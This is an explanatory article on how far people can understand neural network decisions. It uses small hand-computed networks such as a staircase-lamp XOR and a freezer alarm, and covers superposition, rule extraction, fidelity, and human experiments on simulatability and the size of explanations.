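# How far people can follow a neural network's decisions by studying which of its parts act together

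## The parts of a neural network and what it means to explain its decisions

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that combines many simple elements. Its designers choose the elements and their layout, and a training procedure then adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Such networks label photographs, play board games and produce text. Researchers have tried for decades to describe what trained networks have learned. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on turning networks into if-then rules and dates the first such method to 1988.

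Anyone who has a neural network's file can print every weight and repeat every multiplication, but nobody can follow the network's decision that way. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, write that they have a complete description of a trained image classifier but still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing back at the weights. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) grants that a list of all the operations and parameters is a complete explanation, though hardly one that a person can use.

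Lillicrap and Kording suspect that neural networks are hard to understand because they can be compressed only so far. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparably short list of rules for Go, and the weights of a network that plays Go well contain the game's complexity. They report that, as of 2019, researchers could not easily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand even the shrunken networks.

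### A network small enough to compute by hand

In this example, a staircase lamp has one switch at the bottom and one at the top, and it is lit when exactly one switch is up. A network that predicts whether the lamp is lit has two inputs, A and B, each equal to 1 when its switch is up and 0 when it is down.

A unit, or neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The resulting number is the unit's activation. The fixed function here is rectification, which turns negative sums into 0 and leaves the rest alone. Units at the same stage of the computation form a layer, and a layer between the inputs and the output is a hidden layer. The lamp network has one hidden layer of two units:

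unit 1 = max(0, A + B)

unit 2 = max(0, A + B − 1)

output = unit 1 − 2 × unit 2

The four weights on the inputs are all 1, unit 2 has a bias of −1, and the weights into the output are 1 and −2. The output is a number, which a threshold turns into a decision. The lamp is lit if the output is above 0.5.

| A | B | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dark |
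| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | lit |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | lit |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | dark |

Unit 1 counts the switches that are up. Unit 2 stays at zero until both are up, and then cancels unit 1's contribution. Someone who knows this has followed the decision in any ordinary sense. Watching unit 1 alone is not enough, because it is active in three rows of the table and the lamp is dark in one of them.

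The simplest experiment on a part of a network is ablation, which means removing the part, or fixing it at a constant value, and seeing what changes. With unit 2 fixed at 0, the network makes only one mistake, lighting the lamp when both switches are up. This is good evidence of what unit 2 is for, but the result depends on the constant chosen. With unit 2 fixed at 1, the network handles that case correctly but leaves the lamp dark in the two cases where it should be lit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, points out a further difficulty in larger networks, where many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways. If one pathway can stand in for another, removing either may change nothing, so the lack of change does not show that the removed part was idle.

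Some recent experiments suggest that larger networks differ from smaller ones in more than size, and that patience or a fast computer would not be enough to explain them. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) examines a network of 20,486 weights that plays the video game Breakout. The network was not trained. GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, wrote the weights directly to carry out a plan, and only 815 of them were non-zero. Two language models, instructed not to run the network, translated it back into short programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

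Trained networks gave a different result. Goworek and colleagues trained small networks on three games of their own and showed Astra only the weights. Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, such as which action hits a mole in Whac-A-Mole. The comparison is loose, because the translators could analyse the weights with Python while Astra had no tools in the second task, and because the readers were machines, not people. But the weights also look different. The written network has about 4% of its weights set, most of them to large values that make its units behave like switches. A trained network has nearly all of its weights set, mostly to small values, so its computation is spread across many more of them.

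### Concepts spread over several units

Even the lamp network has no hidden unit for "exactly one switch is up". It represents that concept by a combination in which unit 1 is active and unit 2 is at zero, and unit 1 is also active when both switches are up. This is a small example of distributed representation, in which each concept is spread over several units and each unit helps represent several concepts. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and others discussed such representations and Hinton showed that networks can learn them. A person who studies such a network one unit at a time sees only part of each concept and still has to work out how the units combine. That is easy with two units, but ten units that are each either on or off already have 1,024 joint states.

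The concepts that share unit 1 in the lamp network are related, but often a single unit responds to several unrelated things. Such a unit is called polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a unit that is active for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Barez and colleagues call a unit polysemantic only if changing its activation also alters the behaviour connected with each of the concepts. If unit 7 is active for both cities and dates, someone who learns that "unit 7 is above 0.3" still does not know what the network has detected, even though the condition is numerically precise.

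In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point to exceptions, units in an image classifier that respond cleanly to curves, but add that such units seem rare in large language models. They attribute the difference to superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has units. A feature here is a pattern across the units' activations that goes along with some property of the input. When features outnumber units, there are not enough units for each feature to have its own, so some features must share units (*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 2026).

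Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks that had to pass five features, some more important than others, through two hidden numbers. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

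A little trigonometry shows what the pentagon does to anyone who reads one unit at a time. Treat the two hidden numbers as two units (they can be negative here, because rectification comes only afterwards) and let feature 1 lie along the first. At full strength the five features then give these pairs of activations:

| Feature | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 |
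| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Suppose the second unit's activation is 0.59. That could be feature 3 at full strength or feature 2 at about 62% strength, and the first unit's value is needed to tell them apart. But if features 2 and 5 occur together, their activations add up to 0.62 and 0, which is exactly what feature 1 would produce at 62% strength, so the two numbers cannot distinguish these cases. The arrangement therefore works well only when features are rare. They then seldom occur together, and the rectification step can filter out much of the slight interference that a single feature causes in its neighbours.

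Researchers have not settled how far this carries over to large networks. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in language models as a hypothesis, and cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic units arose even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) mentions side effects of training, such as regularisation (a penalty that limits the size of the weights) and noise, as possible causes. It also reports experiments in which early layers held many features in superposition while middle layers contained some units dedicated to a single high-level feature. The cause matters in practice because a change in training might produce cleaner units, with little drawback, if they are polysemantic by accident. If there are more features than units, no choice of units will help, and explanations have to be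 in terms of combinations of units.

### Kinds of explanation and the measure of fidelity

A local explanation accounts for one of a network's decisions, and a global explanation accounts for the behaviour of the whole network. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) treats these as the ends of a scale, with explanations of groups of similar inputs in between. Suppose a lamp is lit when exactly one of two switches is up. That rule is a global explanation, while "the lamp is lit because switch A is up and switch B is down" is a local one. Local explanations are easier to get, but they are also easier to over-generalise. If this one is shortened to "because switch A is up", a reader may conclude that the lamp is lit whenever A is up, which is false when B is up too.

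A second difference is whether the evidence comes from the network's inputs and outputs or from its internal parts. In rule extraction, a pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and fits rules to the outputs it records for different inputs. Four queries are enough for the lamp network. A decompositional method looks for conditions that suffice to make each hidden and output unit active, then chains them together. Unit 1 is active if A or B is up, unit 2 is active if both are, and the output passes its threshold if unit 1 is active and unit 2 is not, so the lamp is lit if A or B is up but not both. The method has to treat every activation as on or off, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe as a general assumption of decompositional methods. Here that discards the difference between activations of 1 and 2 in the first unit, but the rule is still correct.

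The two approaches arrive at the same rule here, but the decompositional one can also reveal differences between networks that the four queries miss. Suppose a second lamp network has hidden units max(0, A − B) and max(0, B − A) and outputs their sum. It gives the same answer as the first network in all four cases, so the queries yield the same rule for both. Inside, however, it works quite differently, with one unit for each way in which a single switch can be up, and it doesn't count how many switches are up. If the switches are replaced with dimmers and both are set to 0.5, the first network outputs 1 and the lamp is lit, while the second outputs 0 and the lamp is dark.

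A pedagogical method could have discovered this by testing half-way settings, but only if someone had thought to try them, and nobody can test every combination of values for a photograph with thousands of pixels. Barez and colleagues make the same point about large models, where two networks may give identical answers even though one relies on sound evidence and the other on a brittle shortcut. A decompositional method, however, has to produce rules for every unit, and it faces all the difficulties of determining what a unit stands for. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most of the rule-extraction methods they reviewed suit networks with few layers.

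Fidelity, the usual measure of whether an explanation matches what it describes, is how often the explanation gives the same answer as the network or the part of the network being explained. It differs from accuracy, which compares answers with the truth. The rule "lit when at least one switch is up" agrees with the lamp network in three cases out of four, so its fidelity is 75%. The same rule has a fidelity of 100% to the damaged network with unit 2 fixed at 0, although the rule and the damaged network both give the wrong answer when both switches are up. Fidelity also depends on how often each input occurs. If both switches are up only one time in a hundred, the rule's fidelity to the intact network rises to 99%, even though the rule still leaves out the one thing that unit 2 does.

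For a person to follow a decision, an explanation has to be of manageable size, and its terms have to stand for things the reader can recognise and reason with. Researchers disagree about whether both are necessary. *Explaining Explanations* calls for descriptions that are simple enough to understand and that use a vocabulary meaningful to the user. Zhang and colleagues require understandable terms but not a manageable size, so by their definition the source code of the Linux operating system is interpretable, even if a developer finds it overwhelming. Lillicrap and Kording hold that, so far at least, nobody has meaningfully understood such a system without a compact description. An explanation must also be true of the network, since it can meet both requirements and still be false. *Explaining Explanations* cites a warning that human ratings favour simpler descriptions, so readers' approval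 doesn't establish that an explanation is true. Fidelity only partly establishes this, because it compares answers, and the two lamp networks gave the same answers by different means.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) shows that an explanation of a network can be right about its structure but wrong about what its outputs mean. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, every weight of a small image classifier with ten outputs, four for kinds of vehicle and six for kinds of animal, but no class names. Claude correctly found a grouping in the weights that separates the four from the six. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which doesn't change the computation. Claude found the group of four again in its new position, but it named the classes in the order of a well-known public dataset, and all its interpretations of pairs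 of classes were wrong. It also mistook a classifier of satellite images, which was correct on 99.57% of its test images, for one trained on photographs of animals. Most of these results come from single runs with one language model, so they are little evidence of how common such errors are.

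## How to test whether a person has understood a decision

People can misread an explanation and still be sure they have understood it, so it is better to set them a task than to ask whether they understand. Someone who understands the lamp network, in which the lamp is lit when exactly one of two switches is up, can predict what happens when both are up. They can also name a change that would alter the output, such as raising switch B when only A is up, which turns the lamp off. They can find an error, such as the wrong answer the network gives when unit 2 is stuck at 0. And they can apply the rule to a new case, such as a corridor lamp with a switch at each end.

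A person may feel that they understand a decision and still fail every one of these tasks. Trust also differs from understanding, because it is a willingness to rely on the network. People can have good reason to trust a network that nobody understands if it has a good record, and they may trust a network less if understanding it reveals a fault. Plausibility is how readily a person accepts an explanation, whether or not they understand it.

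### Predicting a network's output

Simulatability is the degree to which people can predict a model's outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two kinds of test, following earlier work by Hase and Bansal. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered input. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes protocols in which people make predictions first without the explanation and then with it. The difference in accuracy measures how much the explanation helped. The first round is needed because people can often guess well. If a network answers "lit" in 90% of the test cases, someone who always says "lit" scores 90% without knowing anything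 about the network.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) treats simulatability as a property of the model itself and as one of three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take in all of it at once and work out its output. It is decomposable if each part, such as an input or a weight, makes sense on its own. The third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) instead uses "algorithmic transparency" for the mathematical steps from input to output.

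According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a simulatable model is also decomposable. Small neural networks seem to be a counterexample. A person can compute by hand the output of a network that compresses five features into two hidden numbers, even though neither number stands for any one thing. So it makes sense to test the two properties separately, as *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did in a survey about mathematical formulas. It tested simulatability by asking people to pick a formula's output from several choices, and decomposability by asking how the formula behaves when one variable moves within a range.

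### Accuracy on new cases after studying a learned rule

In 1988 Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher, proposed three criteria for machine learning. A weak learner improves its predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people, who then perform better than they would by studying the data alone.

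Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, turned this into a measurement, modelled on the reading tests that schoolchildren take. They define the comprehensibility of a program P for a population S as the mean accuracy with which people from S can use P to classify new cases. The people study P briefly beforehand and may not look at it again, and the new cases are a random sample from the domain that P covers. For a program learned from a set of examples, Michie's ultra-strong criterion then becomes a comparison of two accuracies:

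accuracy after studying the learned program > accuracy after studying the examples alone

The test used an invented chemistry problem with the hidden structure of "grandparent". Two substances are related if a chain of two links connects them through a third substance, and each link can be of either of two kinds. Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples, found the four rules needed. The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew logic and the programming language Prolog. Of these, 22 first tried to find the rules themselves from the examples. Only one succeeded, and the analysis excludes that student. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, and 5.24 on a comparable test after seeing Metagol's rules. The remaining 21 students went straight to the rules and averaged 4.33, which is not significantly different from 5.24.

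The safest comparison is between 1.76 and 4.33, because neither group had taken the test before. That is still a large gain, though some of it may reflect a greater willingness to answer. Five of the seven questions asked whether a relation held, so guessing on those alone would have earned about 2.5 points. An average of 1.76 suggests that many students left questions blank or said they didn't know. The experiment also didn't involve a neural network. Metagol learned its rules directly from examples, so the students were learning a concept, and the rules didn't have to match a network's decisions. The experiment does show that people can use a rule they could not have found themselves. They would need to be able to do at least this with rules extracted from a network.

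### When an explanation lowers performance

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) looked at whether an explanation can make people less accurate. They subtracted people's accuracy without an explanation from their accuracy with one, and called the explanation beneficial if the result was positive and harmful if it was negative.

Their participants played the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players occupy territories on three islands and win by holding either a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Each person chose moves in 15 positions, trained on further positions, and then chose moves in 15 more. The researchers told everyone which training moves were right, but gave only one group explanations, which they had translated from rules that a program had learned. The main analysis covers 58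 people recruited online, 29 in each group. The researchers selected them from a pool of 90 because their initial scores were middling.

The explanations helped people with positions that could be won in two moves (p = 0.028), where the rule is short. The player should move so that they have two threats to complete a set of three and their opponent has none. The explanations had no detectable benefit for wins in one move. For wins in three moves, people performed worse after the explanations (p = 0.005), and Ai and colleagues conclude that these people did worse than if they had practised alone.

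They propose a "cognitive window" to explain this. An explanation does harm if it is too complex for its readers to learn in full, and it brings no benefit if applying it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem directly. The results fit this idea but don't test it independently, because the team estimated how many rules people could manage from what the same participants wrote about their strategies. The evidence for harm is also narrow. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect in either direction, and a small student sample showed no significant effect. Even so, the result rules out the assumption that a correct explanation, written as explicit rules, cannot do harm.

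### When an explanation feels clear

People can follow an explanation correctly and still read more into it than it contains. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants read explanations of a model that sorted patients into high and low risk of a disease. About half were shown a decision tree and the rest a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as a single unit in a neural network does. Both models are simple enough that the explanations were exactly right, so any mistakes came from the readers.

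Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of how important each measurement is to the model overall;
- a map of how one patient's result changes as two measurements vary;
- a sentence giving a small change that would have turned high risk into low;
- the model itself, as a tree diagram or an equation with its weights.

Each explanation came with two statements, which participants marked as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, the bar chart shows that glucose matters most, but not whether a higher body mass index raises or lowers the predicted risk.

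When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants answered correctly 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the sentence and 50% with the model itself. When it didn't, they did best with the sentence, at only 39%, and significantly worse with the other three. "Impossible to infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average.

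People's confidence did not reliably show whether they had made these mistakes. When the explanation settled the question, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not. But when it left the question open, people shown the bar chart or the full model were more confident if they wrongly drew a conclusion than if they saw that they couldn't. Participants also rated the map and the bar chart as easier to understand than the sentence and the full model. The results only partly support Xuan and colleagues' conclusion that the explanations people find easiest are also the most misleading. The sentence misled people less, but in the main regression people recognised the limits of the full model no better than those of the map and the bar chart.

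The 50% for the full model fits poorly with Lipton's first criterion. The tree used only three measurements and the regression seven, so a person could in principle have simulated either one by hand, but these readers did not manage to.

### Correct predictions from a false account

Prediction tests have a weakness of their own, because a person can pass one with a false idea of how the network works. Suppose a freezer has a network that decides when to sound an alarm. Its inputs are whether the door is open, whether the inside light is on and whether the freezer is warm, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. It has a single hidden unit, and the alarm sounds if the output is above 0.5:

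unit 1 = max(0, light + warm − 1)

output = unit 1

The door has a weight of 0, but in every training example the light was on exactly when the door was open. A reader who studies those examples concludes that the network sounds the alarm when the door is open and the freezer is warm. The first four rows below are the training examples, and the last two are new.

| Door open | Light on | Warm | Network | Reader's prediction |
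|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | silent | silent |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | silent | silent |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | silent | silent |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | alarm | alarm |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | silent | alarm |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | alarm | silent |

The reader's account has a fidelity of 100% on the training examples, and would score the same on any new freezers with working bulbs. Over all eight possible inputs its fidelity is 75%, so ten random questions from that wider set would expose the mistake about 94% of the time. A score on Muggleton and colleagues' definition therefore depends heavily on which cases count as the domain. A well-chosen counterfactual question exposes the mistake immediately. Asked whether an alarm sounding with the door open would stop if the bulb failed, the reader says no, but the network turns the alarm off. This is also the error that matters to the owner, because food thaws if the alarm stops while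 the door is open.

A test of whether someone has followed the inside of a network should include questions about changes to its parts as well as its inputs, because questions about inputs alone can miss a mistake. For example, someone who confuses the lamp network that counts switches with the one that has a unit for each switch will still predict every output correctly, as long as each switch is either up or down. The mistake shows only when they predict what happens after a part is changed. With unit 2 fixed at 0, the counting network goes wrong when both switches are up, and the other goes wrong when only B is up.

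Real readers also predict correctly without being able to explain why. In the Island Game, nobody wrote a good description of the strategy for winning in three moves, yet the online players had chosen the right move in about half of the positions they were describing. *No silver bullet* (2023) raises a related problem with decision trees. Anyone can trace the path through a tree to its output, but the path often includes conditions that made no difference. In one example with five features, two of them determine the output whatever the other three are, so a reader who cites the whole path predicts correctly but gives unnecessary reasons.

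Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a counterfactual test on GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI. People saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered question. In a second phase, they could also read the model's own explanation. The instructions told them to predict the model's answer, not give their own. This matters because anyone who knows the facts can predict an accurate model's answers without knowing how it works. The explanations improved people's predictions. But Hong and Roth cite evidence that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so better prediction does not establish that an explanation is true. And since these explanations were in the model's own words, the result is weak evidence about descriptions of its units.

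When the test was repeated with language models in place of people, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model by about 31 percentage points on average but that of a stronger one by only about 15, largely because the stronger model already predicted well without them. The benefit of an explanation therefore depends on who reads it, which complicates the use of language models as a cheap substitute for people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defends this substitution by citing a correlation with human ratings of usefulness. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models can make their predictions without using the explanation at all, in which case a high score would not be evidence of the explanation's quality.

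### Understanding that a quick test can miss

A person may also fail a test despite understanding the network. Suppose a network adds up 40 weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Someone may know what every input means and which way it pushes the result, but be unable to add 40 numbers in their head for a borderline case. It would be odd to say that this person does not understand the network. A fairer test would allow pencil and paper, or have people identify which changes would raise the total. Speed is a weak substitute for accuracy. In another experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, with 78 students, those who took longer tended to score lower, but the correlation was only −0.38, so time accounts for about 14% of the variation in scores.

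What a person can predict from an explanation also depends on their expertise. Coste-Marquis and Marquis give the example of a patient with blurred vision whose doctor suspects Marfan syndrome (*From Explanations to Intelligible Explanations*). This explains the symptom to the doctor, who could also predict others, but the patient has never heard of the syndrome and can predict nothing from its name. They propose telling the patient whatever follows from the explanation and can be put in words he knows, in this case that the condition causes blurred vision, is not short-sightedness, and is hereditary. The patient could then answer a question about the risk to his children, but not one about other symptoms.

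Muggleton and colleagues' definition allows for this because it measures comprehensibility for a particular population. Their main result is also limited to a particular population, since all 43 students could already read logical rules. Among the mostly lay participants in Xuan and colleagues' study, people with more education scored higher on questions about what the explanations contained and about what they left open. A technical background helped significantly only with the first kind of question, so it did not reliably keep people from reading too much into an explanation.

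## The size of an explanation

An explanation has size comprehensibility if it is short and simple enough in form for a person to take in, whatever its terms mean. Much of the literature calls this syntactic simplicity. A program can measure it by counting, without asking anyone. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues point out in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* that this is why most algorithms that aim for comprehensible models use size as their guide. But there are several things to count, and which of two explanations is smaller can depend on which of them is counted.

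*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) gives two lists of rules for recognising poisonous mushrooms, learned from the same data in slightly different ways. Each list picks out 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The first has 11 rules with 13 conditions, and most of its rules have a single condition, such as a foul odour. The second has 7 rules with 35 conditions. Which list is shorter therefore depends on whether we count rules or conditions. Counting conditions also ignores overlap between rules. For example, someone who has smelled the mushroom can check three rules on the first list at once.

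A decision tree is a chart of successive questions whose end points, called leaves, give the answers. Its depth is the largest number of questions needed for any case. Two trees can have the same depth but very different numbers of leaves. For example, with five switches, the trees for "at least one switch is up" and "an odd number of switches are up" both have a depth of 5. The first can stop at the first switch that is up, so it has 6 leaves. The second needs a question about all five switches every time, so it has 32. Depth also describes only the worst case. If 90% of cases reach a leaf after one question and the rest need seven, the depth is 7 but the average is 1.6 questions.

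Researchers usually measure the size of an explanation drawn as a graph, such as a circuit, by counting its edges, or connections. This count leaves out what the connections do. The lamp network, which lights a lamp when exactly one of two switches is up, has six connections. If we change the bias of its second hidden unit from −1 to 0, it still has six connections, but the lamp never lights.

Another method is to save the explanation as a file, compress it and count the bytes. This only partly discounts repetition, because a compression program detects only the kinds it was designed to find. The compressed size also doesn't measure whether the names are meaningful. Replacing "foul odour" with "c17" throughout hardly changes the size, but a reader who doesn't know what "c17" means can no longer use the rules.

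Description length, measured in bits, is the most general of these measures. The minimum description length principle favours the model with the smallest total of

bits to state the model + bits to state the data, given the model

The second term is the length of the corrections needed for the explanation's errors. "The lamp is lit when at least one switch is up" is a short rule, but it needs an exception for the case in which both are up. An empty explanation adds nothing to the first term, but every answer must then be listed in the second. The total therefore combines size with fidelity, and we can use it to rank very different explanations, including sets of rules about units that are active together. However, it depends on the code in which we write the model. In theory we could use the data's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, but no procedure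 can compute it in general.

A description can also be very short but hard to use. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow an example from Randall Munroe, in which a driver is told to take every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents.

### How size depends on the language

Suppose a unit has five inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights of 1 and a bias of −2. It is active when at least three inputs are 1. An M-of-N rule, which requires at least M of N listed literals to be true, can express this in one line as "at least 3 of these 5". In disjunctive normal form (DNF), a rule is a list of alternatives, each a set of literals that must all be true. The same rule then needs an alternative for each of the 10 possible trios, or 30 literals. In DNF, "at least 5 of 10" takes 252 alternatives and 1,260 literals. Anyone who scores the complexity of M-of-N rules has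 to decide which of these lengths to count.

The difference remains if we count bits. One simple code records, for each of the five inputs, whether it appears as it is, negated or not at all. That takes 5 × log₂ 3, or about 7.9 bits, per alternative and about 79 bits for all ten. The M-of-N rule takes about 10.2 bits, enough for one such record and a choice of M from 1 to 5.

Parity is a more extreme case. It is true when an odd number of inputs are on, and the lamp network computes it for two inputs. In DNF, parity of n inputs needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ alternatives of n literals each. Each alternative must include every input, because switching any one input on or off changes whether the total is odd.

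| Inputs | Alternatives | Literals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 |
| 10 | 512 | 5,120 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 10,485,760 |

In English, "an odd number of the inputs are on" is equally long in every row.

Rules that define intermediate terms can achieve much of the saving without a word for "odd". Fürnkranz and colleagues write the five-input case as a chain. Two rules define the parity of inputs 4 and 5, two more combine the result with input 3, and so on, for a total of 8 rules of two literals each. In general the chain needs 2(n − 1) rules, so 20 inputs need 38 rules, while the flat list needs more than half a million. Fürnkranz and colleagues expect people to find the chain much easier but know of no psychological work that establishes this, though they cite a small study by Schmid and others in which people used logical definitions to answer questions about a family tree. The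 results partly confirmed that definitions help when they make the whole shorter.

If a rule extractor returns thousands of alternatives for a unit, the unit may be doing something complicated, or it may be doing something simple that the extractor has no short way to express. We can't tell which from the size of the output.

### Experiments on people

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared three formats. A decision table lists combinations of conditions and their outcomes so that exactly one entry applies to any case. Business students who had used none of the formats before classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. According to a summary by Piltaver and colleagues, the students were faster, more accurate and more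 confident with tables than with trees or rules, and did worse on all three measures when models were larger. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that the link with size was weaker in parts of the study. The advantage of tables means that layout matters too.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), 69 people, some of them data-mining experts, answered 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves and two to four branches at each split. They had to classify a case, find what would have to change for a case to get a different answer, check a statement, and find an unusual property of a class. The depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer the question had the most influence on comprehensibility, though researchers usually overlook it. A large tree can be easy to use if the answer is near the top. Piltaver and colleagues therefore propose measures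 that weight leaves differently, such as a weighted sum of their depths.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how many seconds each kind of complexity added to people's response times. They wrote rules by hand about the food or medicine that suited various aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check a given one, or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a difference. Of 900 people recruited online, 367 passed the practice questions and the other checks.

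One experiment varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each line's output (2 or 5). Another varied the number of intermediate terms (1, 3 or 5), which are combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. Half of the explanations in that experiment named and defined each combination, and the other half spelled it out wherever it occurred. A third varied how often the same condition appeared. The table gives the estimated change in response time among people who answered correctly.

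| Change to the explanation | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more intermediate term | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Spelling out intermediate terms instead of naming them | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more repetition of a condition | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

The effect of repetition was not statistically significant. Going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one intermediate term to five added about 24. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because the instructions put accuracy before speed. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier paper with a very similar design, estimated more than 3 seconds per line and called lines the largest influence, so the exact increases are uncertain.

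The slower responses to named terms may not count against the chain of definitions for parity, because naming terms saved little reading in Lage and colleagues' rules. Each named term there appeared only twice after its definition, in a set of four lines, whereas three definitions in the parity chain save 64 literals out of 80. The slowdown from an additional term may also be partly due to the design, since people had to work through every intermediate term to reach the answer but could skip a line that didn't apply. That would agree with the result for trees, where the part of the explanation needed to answer a question mattered more than the size of the whole.

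*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) examines whether a smaller model also helps people notice its mistakes. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that adds up weighted features. The model had either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and, after rounding, the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from the presentation.

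People who saw two features with their weights were best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw eight features with their weights were worst, and did worse than people who saw no weights at all. This is good evidence that a complete explanation can be too large to help with prediction. (Everyone had first practised on ten apartments, so people without the weights had something to go on.)

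The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The same difference appeared in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high. It almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. So even the two-feature version made the model easier to predict without making its mistakes easier to catch. On ordinary apartments, people who saw that version also followed the model no more closely than people who saw eight features and no weights, although they would have done better to follow it.

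### Preference for longer rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people prefer the shorter of two equally good rules, as we would expect if short explanations were simply better. They asked people which rule was more plausible, so the test measured acceptance rather than understanding.

They collected 2,958 judgements from 390 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. The test of rule length used 1,002 of these, on 158 pairs of rules about mushrooms, quality of life in cities, traffic deaths and film ratings. The two rules in a pair covered about the same number of cases and were about equally reliable, but one was usually longer. For example, one rule called a mushroom edible because of its odour, while the other required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. People rated their preference on a five-point scale, from strongly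 preferring one rule to strongly preferring the other.

The table gives the correlation between length and preference as Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Subject | Pairs | Judgements | τ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |
| Cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Traffic | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
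| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |

Short rules had no advantage in any of the four subjects, and longer rules had some advantage in two. The result for mushrooms is the strongest, but it comes from only ten pairs. The analysis also treated every judgement as independent, even though many came from the same person or concerned the same pair. With so few pairs, people may have been responding to particular conditions in the rules more than to length.

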